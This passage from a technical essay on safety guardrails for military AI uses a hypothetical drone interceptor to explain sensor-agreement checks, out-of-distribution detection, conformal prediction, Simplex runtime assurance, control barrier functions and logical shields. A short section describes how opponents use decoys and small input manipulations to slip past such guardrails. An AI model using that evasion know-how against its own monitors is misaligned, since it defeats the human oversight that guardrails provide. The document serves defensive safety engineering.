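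The guidebook also notes that the quality of the results varies widely with the analysts' expertise, and that STPA does not produce probabilities, so engineers cannot use it to set an acceptable miss rate. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, tried it on a remotely piloted scale model of an airliner, which had no AI, and derived 73 unsafe actions from 33 commands. They judged that it identified risks a test team might otherwise miss, but took a lot of time and was poor at identifying specific hardware or software faults. They left out unsafe actions that could occur only after some other failure. Analysts of a guardrail would have to include such actions, because a guardrail's failure usually matters only after the AI has made a mistake.

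Stumborg and colleagues extracted 4,641 risks from almost 200 existing documents, some by campaigners against autonomous weapons, and reduced them to 565 questions in 13 groups. Engineers can turn each question into a contractual "shall" statement. For example, "Can the IAS [intelligent autonomous system] communicate system malfunctions to the human operator?" becomes "The system shall communicate malfunctions to the operator". The list contains things to consider rather than fixed requirements, because a developer or commander may still decide to accept a risk instead of removing it.

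The list is testable partly because Stumborg and colleagues deleted concerns that nobody could measure, test or otherwise act on, which may include some of the most important ones. Most of the remaining questions have yes-or-no answers, so an interceptor that reported a malfunction a minute late would still get a yes for reporting it. The team asked Pentagon specialists to comment on the list, which helps show whether it is complete, but did not measure whether projects that use it build safer systems.

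The Responsible AI Toolkit, which the 2024 testing manual refers to, organises this kind of work over a project's whole life. *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which produced the toolkit, divides the process into six activities: setting foundations, turning aims into operational terms, improving the system, evaluating its status, logging for traceability, and monitoring it continuously. The process mainly produces "statements of concern", short factual statements of risk that the project team must then plan for. The toolkit links its contents to the five principles and lists more than 70 tools, mostly open-source software.

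The toolkit helps a team remember a topic but does not write the rule. For systems in service, CDAO's *7.1 DETECT* checklist tells teams to establish procedures to disengage, deactivate or roll back a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is close to the wording of the governable principle, so the team still has to work out "within one second" itself. CDAO describes the process as voluntary. In its summary, it calls the toolkit a "Minimum Viable Product" and reports no measured effect on the systems that projects built.

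An Australian project, Athena AI, went further by building legal rules into working software. Its classifier looks for non-combatants, protected symbols, injuries and signs of surrender, and warns an operator that a person or object is not a lawful target. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team developed it. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios that required hard decisions based on limited intelligence. Lawyers, philosophers and human-factors specialists then held workshops on how software could support the law, and produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework that the team reviews every six months. A risk matrix recorded each ethical risk, the action needed, the person responsible and the deadline.

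Athena AI warns the operator but does not block the attack, so it is not an output guardrail, although its classifier could be used in one. The project made "improved ethical decision making" a core performance indicator from the start, but Roberson and colleagues report no results for it, and independent evaluation of how people perform with the system was still to come. They were describing their own project, and Bornstein worked for the company that makes the software.

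### Whether the law of war can become code

Two rules of the law of war are especially hard to turn into software. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects, and to spare civilians and those who have surrendered. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Some writers hold that narrow, conservative rules are enough in limited settings. In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt argue that people can specify the conditions for using military AI ethically as clearly as they do for comparable civilian technology. They favour a "minimally just AI" that would at least avoid the most obvious violations. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" follows the same approach. *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (Daniels and Williams, 2020) shows how law can become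 a design requirement. The law presumes that a person of unknown status is a civilian, so a system that is unsure must ask an operator before doing anything that might cause disproportionate harm, and designers must leave enough time for the operator to answer.

Critics reply that distinction and proportionality require judgement in context, which no list of rules can capture. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer or someone trying to surrender, depending on what he intends. Proportionality compares civilian deaths with military advantage, which have no common unit, and the advantage depends on a commander's plans, which no sensor can detect. Galliott and colleagues call worries about distinction and proportionality reasonable, but think they justify regulation rather than a ban. Their argument relies partly on the claim that democratic countries thoroughly test new capabilities before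 adopting them. That claim has been harder to take for granted since the Pentagon created a board in 2026 with power to waive testing rules.

Narrow rules work well in easy cases. Suppose a drone of a type that carries explosives flies in from the sea towards an airfield's runway at night. It is too small to hold a person, the commander has closed the airfield to other traffic, and nobody is underneath. A guardrail can check each of these facts against sensor data, a map and the airfield's status. The expected harm to civilians is close to zero, so the guardrail does not need to weigh it against military advantage. Critics can accept this result and still rightly point out that people made the legal judgement earlier, when they wrote the rule and closed the airfield. Rules are still worth having, but they need to be written with care.

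The rules work less well if a similar drone takes off from a village beside the airfield with a parcel under it. The parcel may hold blood samples from the clinic, or a grenade. If the interceptor strikes now, the wreckage will fall on a crowded market. In ten seconds the drone will be over open fields, but it will also be close to a transport aircraft that is loading wounded soldiers. Distinction depends on the purpose of the flight, and proportionality on how many people might die in each place. A conservative guardrail would block any attack over the village and refer the track to the operator. The operator would have ten seconds to decide.

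That response is probably lawful, since the law rarely requires a force to attack, but the wounded may die as a result. The rule removes the need to judge proportionality by forbidding attacks where that judgment would be required. It also depends on an accurate map, and would permit an attack above the crowd if the market moved to the fields for a festival.

The critics are therefore right that such rules do not reproduce legal judgement. A reliable ban on some unlawful attacks is still worth having, but a commander should not treat an attack as lawful merely because the guardrail allowed it.

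### The specification gap

A guardrail that passes verification can still fail validation if its rule does not match the principle behind it, a mismatch called the specification gap.

The command limiters in the XQ-58A's flight computer had such a gap. They clipped each of the AI's control inputs to a minimum and a maximum. A tester could have sent one oversized command after another and seen the limiters clip them all. But safety also depended on how commands combined over time, which the rule did not cover. Bowers and Thomas found that the limiters did not prevent unsafe combinations of inputs that were each within their own limits. The limiters also did not take account of earlier commands, so the AI could have swung the aircraft back and forth by growing amounts.

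Enforcing the existing rule more reliably does little to close such a gap. Suppose again that the interceptor's classifier causes it to propose two launches a month against crewed aircraft, and that the rule protecting the landing corridor covers three-quarters of these cases. If the guardrail misses a share *m* of the cases its rule covers, the number of wrong launches each month is 2 × (0.75*m* + 0.25). Cutting *m* from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent reduces that number only from 0.515 to about 0.502. Widening the rule to cover nine cases in ten, with *m* still at 1 per cent, reduces it to about 0.22.

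Testing can also fail to reveal the gap. Testers who base their cases on the wording of the corridor rule will stage only cases inside the corridor and report a miss rate of about 1 per cent. If they start from the hazard, which is a launch against a crewed aircraft anywhere, and stage cases in proportion to how often they arise, they will find that the same guardrail misses about 26 per cent.

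## Guardrails on inputs

Even a well-written rule fails if the data it works from are wrong. If the radar wrongly places a light aeroplane 300 metres outside the landing corridor, the corridor rule will permit a launch against it. Input guardrails are meant to catch such data. The interceptor's guardrail inspects radar tracks and pictures, whereas a language model's filters written prompts. Engineers can check the tracks and pictures for broken signals, compare one sensor with another, compare the current conditions with those they have tested, and look for pictures unlike the training data. Each check is harder than the one before, because the engineers know less in advance about the fault they are looking for.

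### Broken signals

A plausibility check tests whether a reading is physically possible. If two radar readings taken one second apart show that an object has moved 400 metres, it would have to be flying faster than sound. Light aircraft and small propeller drones cannot do that, so the guardrail rejects the reading. A signal-health check tests the sensor itself, for example whether its data are recent or whether one of its channels has stopped sending data.

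A guardrail that checks only the time stamps on thermal video can accept repeated pictures as new ones. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, surveyed nine public collections of infrared drone footage. Thermal cameras under export restrictions often take fewer than nine pictures a second, and the recorder repeats them to fill a video that runs at 25 pictures a second. An aeroplane flying at 50 metres a second moves more than five metres between real pictures, but the copies don't show that movement. Comparing the pixels of successive pictures exposes the copies. The researchers also found one detector that mistook on-screen characters for drones and another that lost a visible drone when the camera abruptly changed its contrast.

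Engineers can write a check for each of these faults, but only after someone has noticed it. A sharp, recent picture of an aeroplane passes every such check, even if the classifier then labels the aeroplane a drone.

### Agreement between independent sensors

Comparing two sensors can expose an error that neither would reveal alone. Suppose a radar's position errors have a standard deviation of 8 metres and a camera's 6 metres. If the errors are unrelated, the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10 metres. Engineers might allow a difference of up to three times that, or 30 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, two healthy sensors tracking the same object would exceed this limit only about three times in a thousand, so a larger difference suggests a fault or two separate objects.

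The check is more useful when the sensors fail for different reasons. If each gives a bad position for one track in a hundred and the failures are unrelated, both fail on one track in 10,000. If heavy rain or some other shared cause accounts for a tenth of each sensor's failures, both fail on about one in 1,000. Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer causes of failure. A thermal camera, unlike an ordinary one, works without light, but it struggles when a drone is as warm as its background. Lenhard and colleagues found that a detector missed 65 per cent of drones under this condition and 38 per cent otherwise. Radar can help in such cases because it does not depend on the drone's temperature.

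Requiring agreement also means refusing more tracks. The detector with the fewest misses in the same tests missed 42 per cent of drones, and 37 per cent of its detections were false. Only 3 per cent of a larger detector's detections were false, but it missed 54 per cent of drones. These figures are for single pictures, so if the interceptor needed confirmation from one thermal picture, it would refuse at least four drones in ten. A camera that follows a track for several seconds gets more chances to detect the drone, though it often repeats its mistakes.

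Agreement between models on an object's position is also more trustworthy than agreement on its label. Lenhard and colleagues reviewed the errors and found aircraft that the detector consistently mistook for drones. A "drone" label from a second model would therefore add little protection for a light aeroplane.

### Conditions that nobody has tested

An envelope monitor, which blocks launches outside the operating envelope, needs no learned model, but the engineers must choose the right conditions to monitor.

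In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested how accurately a network named 40 types of civilian vehicle when the radar looked down more or less steeply than in training. The images came from synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures of the ground from above. With the amount of training data held fixed, the network named 57 per cent of vehicles correctly when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

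In a further experiment, 30 vehicle types had training pictures at the test angle and ten did not. For those ten, with a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy fell to 9 per cent, and the network labelled 89.5 per cent of their pictures as one of the other 30 types. A monitor that only checked whether the training data included this angle would have let all these pictures through. Shaya therefore proposes measuring the gap separately for each vehicle type the picture might show, and deferring to an analyst when it is large. The experiments support this reasoning but do not test the rule. For the interceptor, the rule would mean checking whether the classifier's training data included microlights at this angle, as well as drones.

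The background behind an object is easy to leave off the list of conditions. Shaya's network scored 96.8 per cent on scenes like those in its training data and 22.8 per cent in new surroundings, partly because it had learned to recognise the background. Lenhard and colleagues' large detector missed 12 per cent of drones over water, 22 per cent against the sky and 68 per cent in urban areas. An airfield's monitor should therefore record whether an object is in front of open sky or a row of hangars.

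A flight may also be within the tested range for every condition and still involve a combination that nobody has tested. Ten conditions with three levels each can combine in 59,049 ways.

### Pictures unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs without a list of conditions. It scores how familiar each picture is and rejects pictures that score below a threshold. The usual scores come from inside the classifier, so the guardrail acts after the classifier has processed the picture but before the planning software uses the label.

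The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. Suppose the interceptor's classifier gives each picture a raw score *z* for drone, crewed aircraft and bird. A function called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to one:

*p*ₖ(*x*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃)]

The familiarity score, in the form that *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) gives it, is the largest share:

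*S*(*x*) = maxₖ *p*ₖ(*x*)

The alternative is to measure distance from the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the list of numbers *f*(*x*) that the network computes just before its final layer. They calculate the average list μₖ for each class and a matrix *V* that describes how the numbers usually vary together. The score is

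*M*(*x*) = maxₖ [−(*f*(*x*) − μₖ)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μₖ)]

The score is the negative square of the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, a distance measured relative to the usual variation. If each picture is described by a single number with a standard deviation of 2, a picture 6 units from the nearest average is three standard deviations away and scores −9.

Engineers set the threshold by scoring ordinary pictures that they kept out of training and choosing a value that, say, 5 per cent of the scores fall below. This fixes the false-alarm rate on ordinary pictures, but the miss rate remains unknown because it depends on unfamiliar objects that the engineers may not have seen themselves.

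Confidence can be a poor guide because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes. A weather balloon might get raw scores of 4 for drone, 1 for crewed aircraft and 0 for bird. Softmax would turn these into 94 per cent confidence that it is a drone, which only means that "drone" fits better than the other two labels.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for a common type of network. These networks divide the possible inputs into regions and apply a straight-line formula in each. An input that keeps moving away from the training data in one direction eventually enters a last region and stays there. In that region each class's raw score changes at a constant rate, and the rates almost always differ, so one score keeps pulling ahead and confidence approaches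 100 per cent. If the score for "drone" gains 0.1 on its only rival per unit of distance, confidence is 99.3 per cent when the lead reaches 5 and 99.995 per cent when it reaches 10. The theorem does not strictly apply to pictures, because a pixel's brightness has limits, but Hein and colleagues still produced unfamiliar pictures on which networks were highly confident.

### How well detection works on realistic data

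In one early test by Lee and colleagues, the distance score detected 90.9 per cent of unfamiliar pictures when the threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of ordinary ones. The best earlier method detected 45.6 per cent. But the unfamiliar pictures came from a collection with quite different contents, and changes of place, camera or season are harder to detect.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested such a change. They trained a network on one collection of aerial scenes and tested it on the same kinds of scene from another. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 84 per cent. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar picture as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. The distance score reached 0.773, the best of six methods, and the confidence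 score reached 0.724.

At a setting with a 95 per cent true-positive rate, the distance score's false-positive rate was 85.4 per cent. Researchers define these rates in two ways, so the detector either catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar pictures but also flags 85 per cent of ordinary ones, or accepts 95 per cent of ordinary pictures but also accepts 85 per cent of unfamiliar ones. The interceptor could not work with either. The confidence score's false-positive rate was about as bad, at 83 per cent. These results are for one network and one pair of picture collections, and better methods may exist.

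Radar results look much better, but the test was easier. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) reports AUROC values between 0.941 and 0.991 for car radar. The researchers created the unfamiliar inputs by removing receiver channels and adding noise. A detector that can flag data from a damaged radar may still fail to flag an unusual aircraft.

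Lenhard and colleagues trained an infrared drone detector on one collection of images and found that it missed 99.9 per cent of the drones in another. The second collection showed temperature in artificial colours instead of greys, which may be part of the reason. They did not test whether a monitor could detect the change in data, but a simple check on the picture format would have caught the difference in colour.

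Detection improves when a test compares a whole batch of pictures with the training data. Almansour and Tonguz tried batches of 16, 32 and 64, and larger batches generally worked better. Batch testing suits slow changes such as a dirty lens or the first snow, but it cannot pick out a single strange track.

A network can also classify an unfamiliar picture correctly. In the aerial test, it named 84 per cent of the new scenes correctly, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would have rejected mostly correct answers. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out a different problem, which is that the standard measures leave out unknown objects that an object detector misses. If the interceptor's camera software never marks a paraglider as an object, the guardrail cannot score it.

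### Prediction sets with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction replaces the classifier's single label with a set of possible labels and a stated error rate. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, applies it to drone footage of events such as floods and traffic collisions. Engineers set aside *n* labelled pictures for calibration and calculate how badly the true label fits each one, most simply as one minus the classifier's confidence in that label. They choose an error rate α, sort these values from smallest to largest, and take as the cut-off *q* the value in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The set for a new picture contains every label that fits at least that well:

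*C*(*x*) = {*k* : 1 − *p*ₖ(*x*) ≤ *q*}

With 99 calibration pictures and an error rate of 10 per cent, *q* is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.7, the set includes every label with a confidence of at least 30 per cent. A track that the classifier rates 62 per cent drone, 33 per cent crewed aircraft and 5 per cent bird therefore gets the set {drone, crewed aircraft}, and the guardrail refers it to the operator.

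Over many pictures, the set will contain the true label at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds even if the classifier is poor, though the sets will then be larger and less useful. The guarantee assumes that the new pictures and the calibration pictures are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same source and that their order carries no information.

According to *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026), the guarantee is also an average and need not hold for any particular group. Suppose 300 of the airfield's 10,000 monthly tracks are crewed aircraft. A 10 per cent error rate allows 1,000 sets to omit the true label, and these could include the sets for all 300 crewed aircraft. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating on crewed aircraft alone. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to set an alert for a chosen miss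 rate. To guarantee a miss rate of 1 per cent, the engineers would need at least 99 crewed aircraft for calibration.

The method can also put a margin around a position. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, enlarge the box a detector draws around a runway so that it should miss part of the runway no more often than a chosen error rate. The interceptor's guardrail could add a similar margin around an aircraft's estimated position before applying the corridor rule.

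All these guarantees weaken when the new data differ from the calibration data. In a COVID-19 case study, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that sets built to contain the true answer 90 per cent of the time did so between 12 and 100 per cent of the time after conditions changed. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a different mix of classes is enough to break the guarantee. An air show that brings many light aircraft to an airfield could break it, even if each aircraft resembles those in the calibration data.

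An object of an unknown kind may not produce a large set. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) classified light from short-lived astronomical events. At a 10 per cent error rate, 77.5 per cent of the sets for events of unknown kinds contained exactly one label, which was necessarily wrong. At a 20 per cent error rate, 40 per cent of the sets were empty, and a guardrail could reject inputs that produce an empty set. Still, prediction sets work best for telling familiar kinds of object apart, and the guardrail needs another check for unfamiliar ones.

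### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of the airfield's 10,000 monthly tracks lie outside tested conditions, and a detector misses 5 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900. It flags 95 unfamiliar tracks and 495 normal ones, so only 16 per cent of its 590 alarms are correct.

The crew would get about 20 alarms a day, of which three would be correct. After a few weeks of finding normal traffic behind most of them, an operator could easily start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly, including the correct ones.

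Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. If the scores of normal and unfamiliar tracks follow bell curves of equal width, the same detector could run at any of these settings:

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Unfamiliar tracks flagged | Normal tracks flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8% | 1% | 83 | 99 | 46% |
| 5% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
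| 1% | 16.8% | 99 | 1,660 | 6% |

The last setting catches four more unfamiliar tracks than the middle one but raises alarms to almost 60 a day. If the extra work leads the crew to dismiss one in ten of the real alarms they would otherwise have investigated, the airfield loses more than it gains. One solution is to decide first how many false alarms the crew can handle. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) does this with microphones, fixing the false-alarm rate at 1 or 5 per cent, measuring how many drones the system still detects, and checking both on recordings from elsewhere.

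The table's assumption about the detector is also optimistic, since its AUROC would be 0.99, about the best value in the test with artificially damaged radar. With the distance score's error rates on the aerial scenes, 1 to 3 per cent of alarms would be correct, depending on which definition of the false-positive rate applies.

Checking flagged tracks with a second sensor helps more than changing the threshold. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes an imagined camp where a wide-area sensor finds moving objects and close-up cameras then film them. Suppose such a camera examined the airfield's 590 flagged tracks, also with 5 per cent error rates, and its errors were unrelated to the detector's. It would confirm the alarms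 for about 90 unfamiliar tracks and 25 normal ones, so 78 per cent of the alarms that reach the operator would be right. However, ten unfamiliar tracks would be missed instead of five.

The share of correct alarms also changes with the weather. If fog puts half of all tracks outside tested conditions, 95 per cent of the same detector's alarms are correct. An operator who has learned to ignore its alarms on clear days would then ignore correct warnings.

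### Opponents who choose the input

All these error rates describe natural variation, such as weather or wear on a lens. An opponent can make a 5 per cent miss rate meaningless by finding inputs that the guardrail wrongly accepts and using them repeatedly. A decoy can defeat out-of-distribution detection because it is designed to resemble something familiar. Small manipulations of the input are a separate danger. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists models' sensitivity to small input changes among the reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

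Testers measure robustness by looking for the worst case instead of the average. They state what the opponent can change and how much the opponent knows about the guardrail, search within those limits for inputs that defeat it, and report the miss rate on the inputs they find. Hein and colleagues did this with a network they had trained to be unsure about random noise. They limited how far each pixel could change and searched, more thoroughly than in training, for the version of the noise that made the network most confident. Such a result shows only that the guardrail withstood that search, and a more skilled opponent might still defeat it.

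Using sensors that work on different physical principles makes deception harder, because a decoy has to produce a convincing radar return and heat signature at the same time. But an opponent may also want the guardrail to reject an input, because strange readings could then ground the interceptor just as jamming could.

### The cost of refusing

Holding fire is a safe fallback only if nothing dangerous is approaching. Suppose 20 drones attack the airfield, and smoke from the first explosion drifts across the cameras. Nobody has tested the classifier in smoke, so the detector flags 19 of the 20 tracks. All 19 alarms are correct, but if the guardrail holds fire on those tracks, the airfield can engage only one drone.

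Handing the tracks to the operator doesn't solve this. If 19 drones are 60 seconds away and each decision takes ten seconds, the operator can judge only six. The other 13 get through, and any deaths they cause result from the decision to reject the input.

That is a reason to reject as little input as possible. The guardrail could discard the smoky picture but keep the radar track. It could then permit a launch if the object's speed and size match a drone's and the airfield is closed to other traffic. A commander could also approve a looser threshold in advance for use during an attack.

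The argument against loosening the threshold during an attack is that friendly aircraft are also most likely to look strange then. A damaged aeroplane may return trailing smoke, with a dead transponder and off its usual approach, and the guardrail would flag it for the same reasons as the drones. With a looser threshold, the crew's safety would depend on the classifier in conditions where nobody knows its error rate. The case for loosening is therefore strongest when other evidence rules out a crew, such as the object being too small to carry a person.

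Engineers can judge such a compromise only if they know which tracks the guardrail rejected. If a trial counts wrong launches but ignores rejections, the strictest guardrail will always score best. Testers should also record what each rejected track turned out to be and whether the interceptor could have stopped it.

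## Guardrails on outputs

A system can make a bad decision even when its data are sound, as the case of the light aeroplane at dusk showed. The interceptor's output guardrail therefore checks every proposed launch and steering command.

### Fixed limits

The simplest output guardrails compare a proposed action with a limit that people have set in advance.

| Limit | Example for the interceptor | What the guardrail must know |
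|---|---|---|
| Closed area | Never fly over the passenger terminal | The interceptor's position, and an accurate map |
| Time limit | Disarm 90 seconds after launch | The time since launch |
| Permitted target class | Attack only drones | What the object is |
| Weapon interlock | No launch unless the operator has turned a key | The state of a switch |

The time limit is the easiest to trust, because it needs only a counter that starts at launch. Fog and jamming don't affect it. An interlock can be almost as simple. If removing the key physically breaks the firing circuit, no software error can cause a launch while the key is out. Enforcing a closed area requires an up-to-date map and a position reading, which jamming or a faulty receiver can falsify. The limit on target class needs the most information, because the guardrail has to identify the object, which is the task the classifier got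 wrong.

All these limits apply regardless of circumstances, so the timer will disarm an interceptor even when it is one second away from a hostile drone. Commanders may still accept that, because a timer and a map are the most direct way to meet Directive 3000.09's requirement on time and area.

The guardrail only has to block a launch command it rejects, but once the interceptor is flying, the guardrail has to replace a rejected steering command with a better one.

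### A trusted backup for an untrusted controller

The standard design for replacing commands is the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance that dates from the 1990s. Its first purpose, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), was to let engineers try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while a system was running. On the interceptor it would work like this:

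1. The untrusted controller, here the AI planning software, proposes a steering command.
2. The monitor, a short program that engineers have verified, reads the interceptor's position and speed. It predicts whether the backup could still keep the interceptor out of every closed area after this command.
3. If the backup could, the switch passes the command to the motors.
4. If not, the switch connects the backup controller, which brakes and then flies to empty ground.
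5. Once the interceptor is well clear of the limit, the monitor may return control to the planning software.

The second step matters most because the monitor must switch while recovery is still possible. If it waited until the interceptor was over the terminal, it would act too late. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a related design for autonomous vehicles, describes the switching condition as the boundary of the region from which the backup can recover. It also gives the example of the Boeing 777 airliner, which runs a complex controller for good performance. A secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

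Simplex is attractive for military AI because engineers do not have to understand the untrusted controller. If the monitor, switch and backup work, the limit holds whatever the planning software outputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for this reason, since design work and testing cannot guarantee that a learned system will meet only situations its designers anticipated.

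Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about the backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey, describes two approaches. Some engineers thoroughly verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic before the system flies. Others assume nothing about the backup and check its plan during the flight. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. At each moment the backup supplies a complete escape plan, and the monitor simulates whether the plan would still be safe after the untrusted controller's next command. If the plan fails, the system carries out the last plan that passed. In simulations of groups of F-16s, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

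That approach lets engineers use a capable backup that nobody could verify in advance. However, safety then depends on the simulation, which must correctly predict how the aircraft and everything near it will move, and do so fast enough to be useful.

The Department of Defense's testing guidebook describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy that can guide the system to a fail-safe condition. Testers can then try more aggressive manoeuvres, because the wrapper should prevent the worst outcomes. The guidebook also lists drawbacks, including that the monitor uses computing power, adds complexity, and needs its own verification and validation. The hardest part is defining a safety boundary that depends on many variables and checking it in real time.

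The guidebook also allows machine learning in the anomaly detector, but a monitor that relied on a learned model would bring back the problem the monitor was meant to solve. It claims that runtime assurance ensures ethical deployment by enforcing predefined constraints, but even perfect enforcement does not close a specification gap.

A monitor and the system it watches can fail from the same cause, just as two sensors can. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours giving them different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. If the interceptor's planning software relies on the camera, the monitor should take an aircraft's position from the radar.

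### Where to set the trigger

Suppose the interceptor is flying straight towards the terminal at speed *v*. The guardrail detects this, but the interceptor's motion doesn't change for a delay τ while the sensors report, the monitor calculates, the switch operates and the motors respond. In that time the interceptor covers *v*τ metres.

It then brakes with deceleration *a*. Its speed falls to zero in *v*/*a* seconds, and its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/(2*a*) metres. If its position may be wrong by *e* metres, the trigger distance is

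*D* = *v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

At 50 metres a second, with a delay of 0.4 seconds and a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the interceptor travels 20 metres before it starts to brake and 125 metres while braking, or 145 metres in total. To allow for a position error of 15 metres, the guardrail must act at 160 metres.

Speed affects the trigger distance most, because the formula squares it. A tailwind that raised the ground speed to 60 metres a second would increase the trigger distance to 219 metres. A weak battery that cut the deceleration to 8 metres per second squared would increase it to 191 metres, so a guardrail still set to 160 could let the interceptor cross the boundary by up to 31 metres. Engineers should therefore use the highest speed and weakest braking they expect within the operating envelope. They can also make the backup a turn instead of braking. At 60 metres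 a second, the interceptor's tightest turn has a radius of 120 metres, so it needs 120 metres of forward travel to turn parallel to the boundary, compared with 180 to brake.

The standards body ASTM International turned this kind of reasoning into requirements for uncrewed aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). The standard separates the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from an earlier threshold that triggers the backup, which controls the aircraft between the two. In the example, the edge of the terminal is the bound, and the line 160 metres away is the threshold. If the aircraft crosses the bound, the runtime assurance has failed, even if the planning software caused the problem. Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, which is why the formula includes τ. ASTM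 still lists the 2021 version as active.

The standard also defines where the protection exists at all. Let each *M* be the set of conditions in which one monitor reliably detects trouble, and each *R* the set in which one backup reliably recovers from it. The coverage is

*C* = (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …)

The system is covered only in conditions where at least one monitor and at least one backup both work. If the monitor works in any wind but engineers have shown that the backup can brake only in winds up to 15 metres a second, the system has no coverage in stronger winds, and designers must keep it from operating in them.

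A larger margin protects the terminal better but ends more legitimate chases. ASTM advises designers to set the threshold so that the false-alarm rate is acceptable, and to prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly back and forth. For example, the backup could take over at 160 metres and return control only at 200. ASTM also warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a poor controller.

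### Correcting a command gradually

A switch allows the AI's command in full or rejects it altogether. A control barrier function can instead change the command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. Engineers write a function *h* of the system's state *x* that is zero or more in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. They then require every command to satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

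where γ is a positive constant. The condition lets the interceptor approach the limit, but more slowly the closer it gets. If *h* starts above zero, it can shrink no faster than *h*(0)e^(−γ*t*), which never becomes negative. The guardrail picks whichever command meets the condition and is closest to the one the AI proposed.

For the closed area, let *d* be the distance to the terminal. A suitable function is the distance left over after full braking:

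*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

If the commanded deceleration is *u*, then *d* shrinks at the rate *v* and the braking distance shrinks at the rate *vu*/*a*. The condition becomes

*u* ≥ *a*(1 − γ*h*/*v*)

Suppose an interceptor is flying at 50 metres per second, its maximum deceleration is 10 metres per second squared, and γ is 1 per second. At 175 metres from the terminal, *h* is 50, and the interceptor may keep its speed but not accelerate. If it is still flying at that speed at 150 metres, it must brake at 5 metres per second squared or more, and at 125 metres it must brake as hard as it can. The delay and the position error would add about 35 metres to each distance.

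The planning software therefore keeps some control for longer, and the interceptor avoids sudden stops. But the mathematical guarantee depends on an accurate model of the aircraft's motion, accurate measurements, motors that deliver the commanded braking, and a computer that repeats the calculation fast enough. There must also be a command that satisfies every condition at once, and there may not be one if the terminal requires a left turn and an approaching aeroplane requires a right turn. Finding a valid function *h* for a fast aircraft in three dimensions is much harder than in this example.

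### Shields built from logical rules

Some limits concern the order of events more than distances. In a method called shielding, engineers write these limits as rules in formal logic, and software works out which actions could ever lead to a violation. The method became well known through a 2018 paper on reinforcement learning by Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues.

Suppose the interceptor may cross the landing corridor to reach a drone on the other side, but must never be in the corridor at the same time as a crewed aircraft. If *I* means that the interceptor is in the corridor and *A* that a crewed aircraft is, the rule is

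always not (*I* and *A*)

Engineers first divide time into steps of, say, five seconds and list every combination of positions. The software removes the combinations that break the rule. It then removes those from which the interceptor cannot be sure of avoiding a removed combination, whatever the aircraft does next:

*W*ₙ₊₁ = {*s* in *W*ₙ : some action leads only to states in *W*ₙ}

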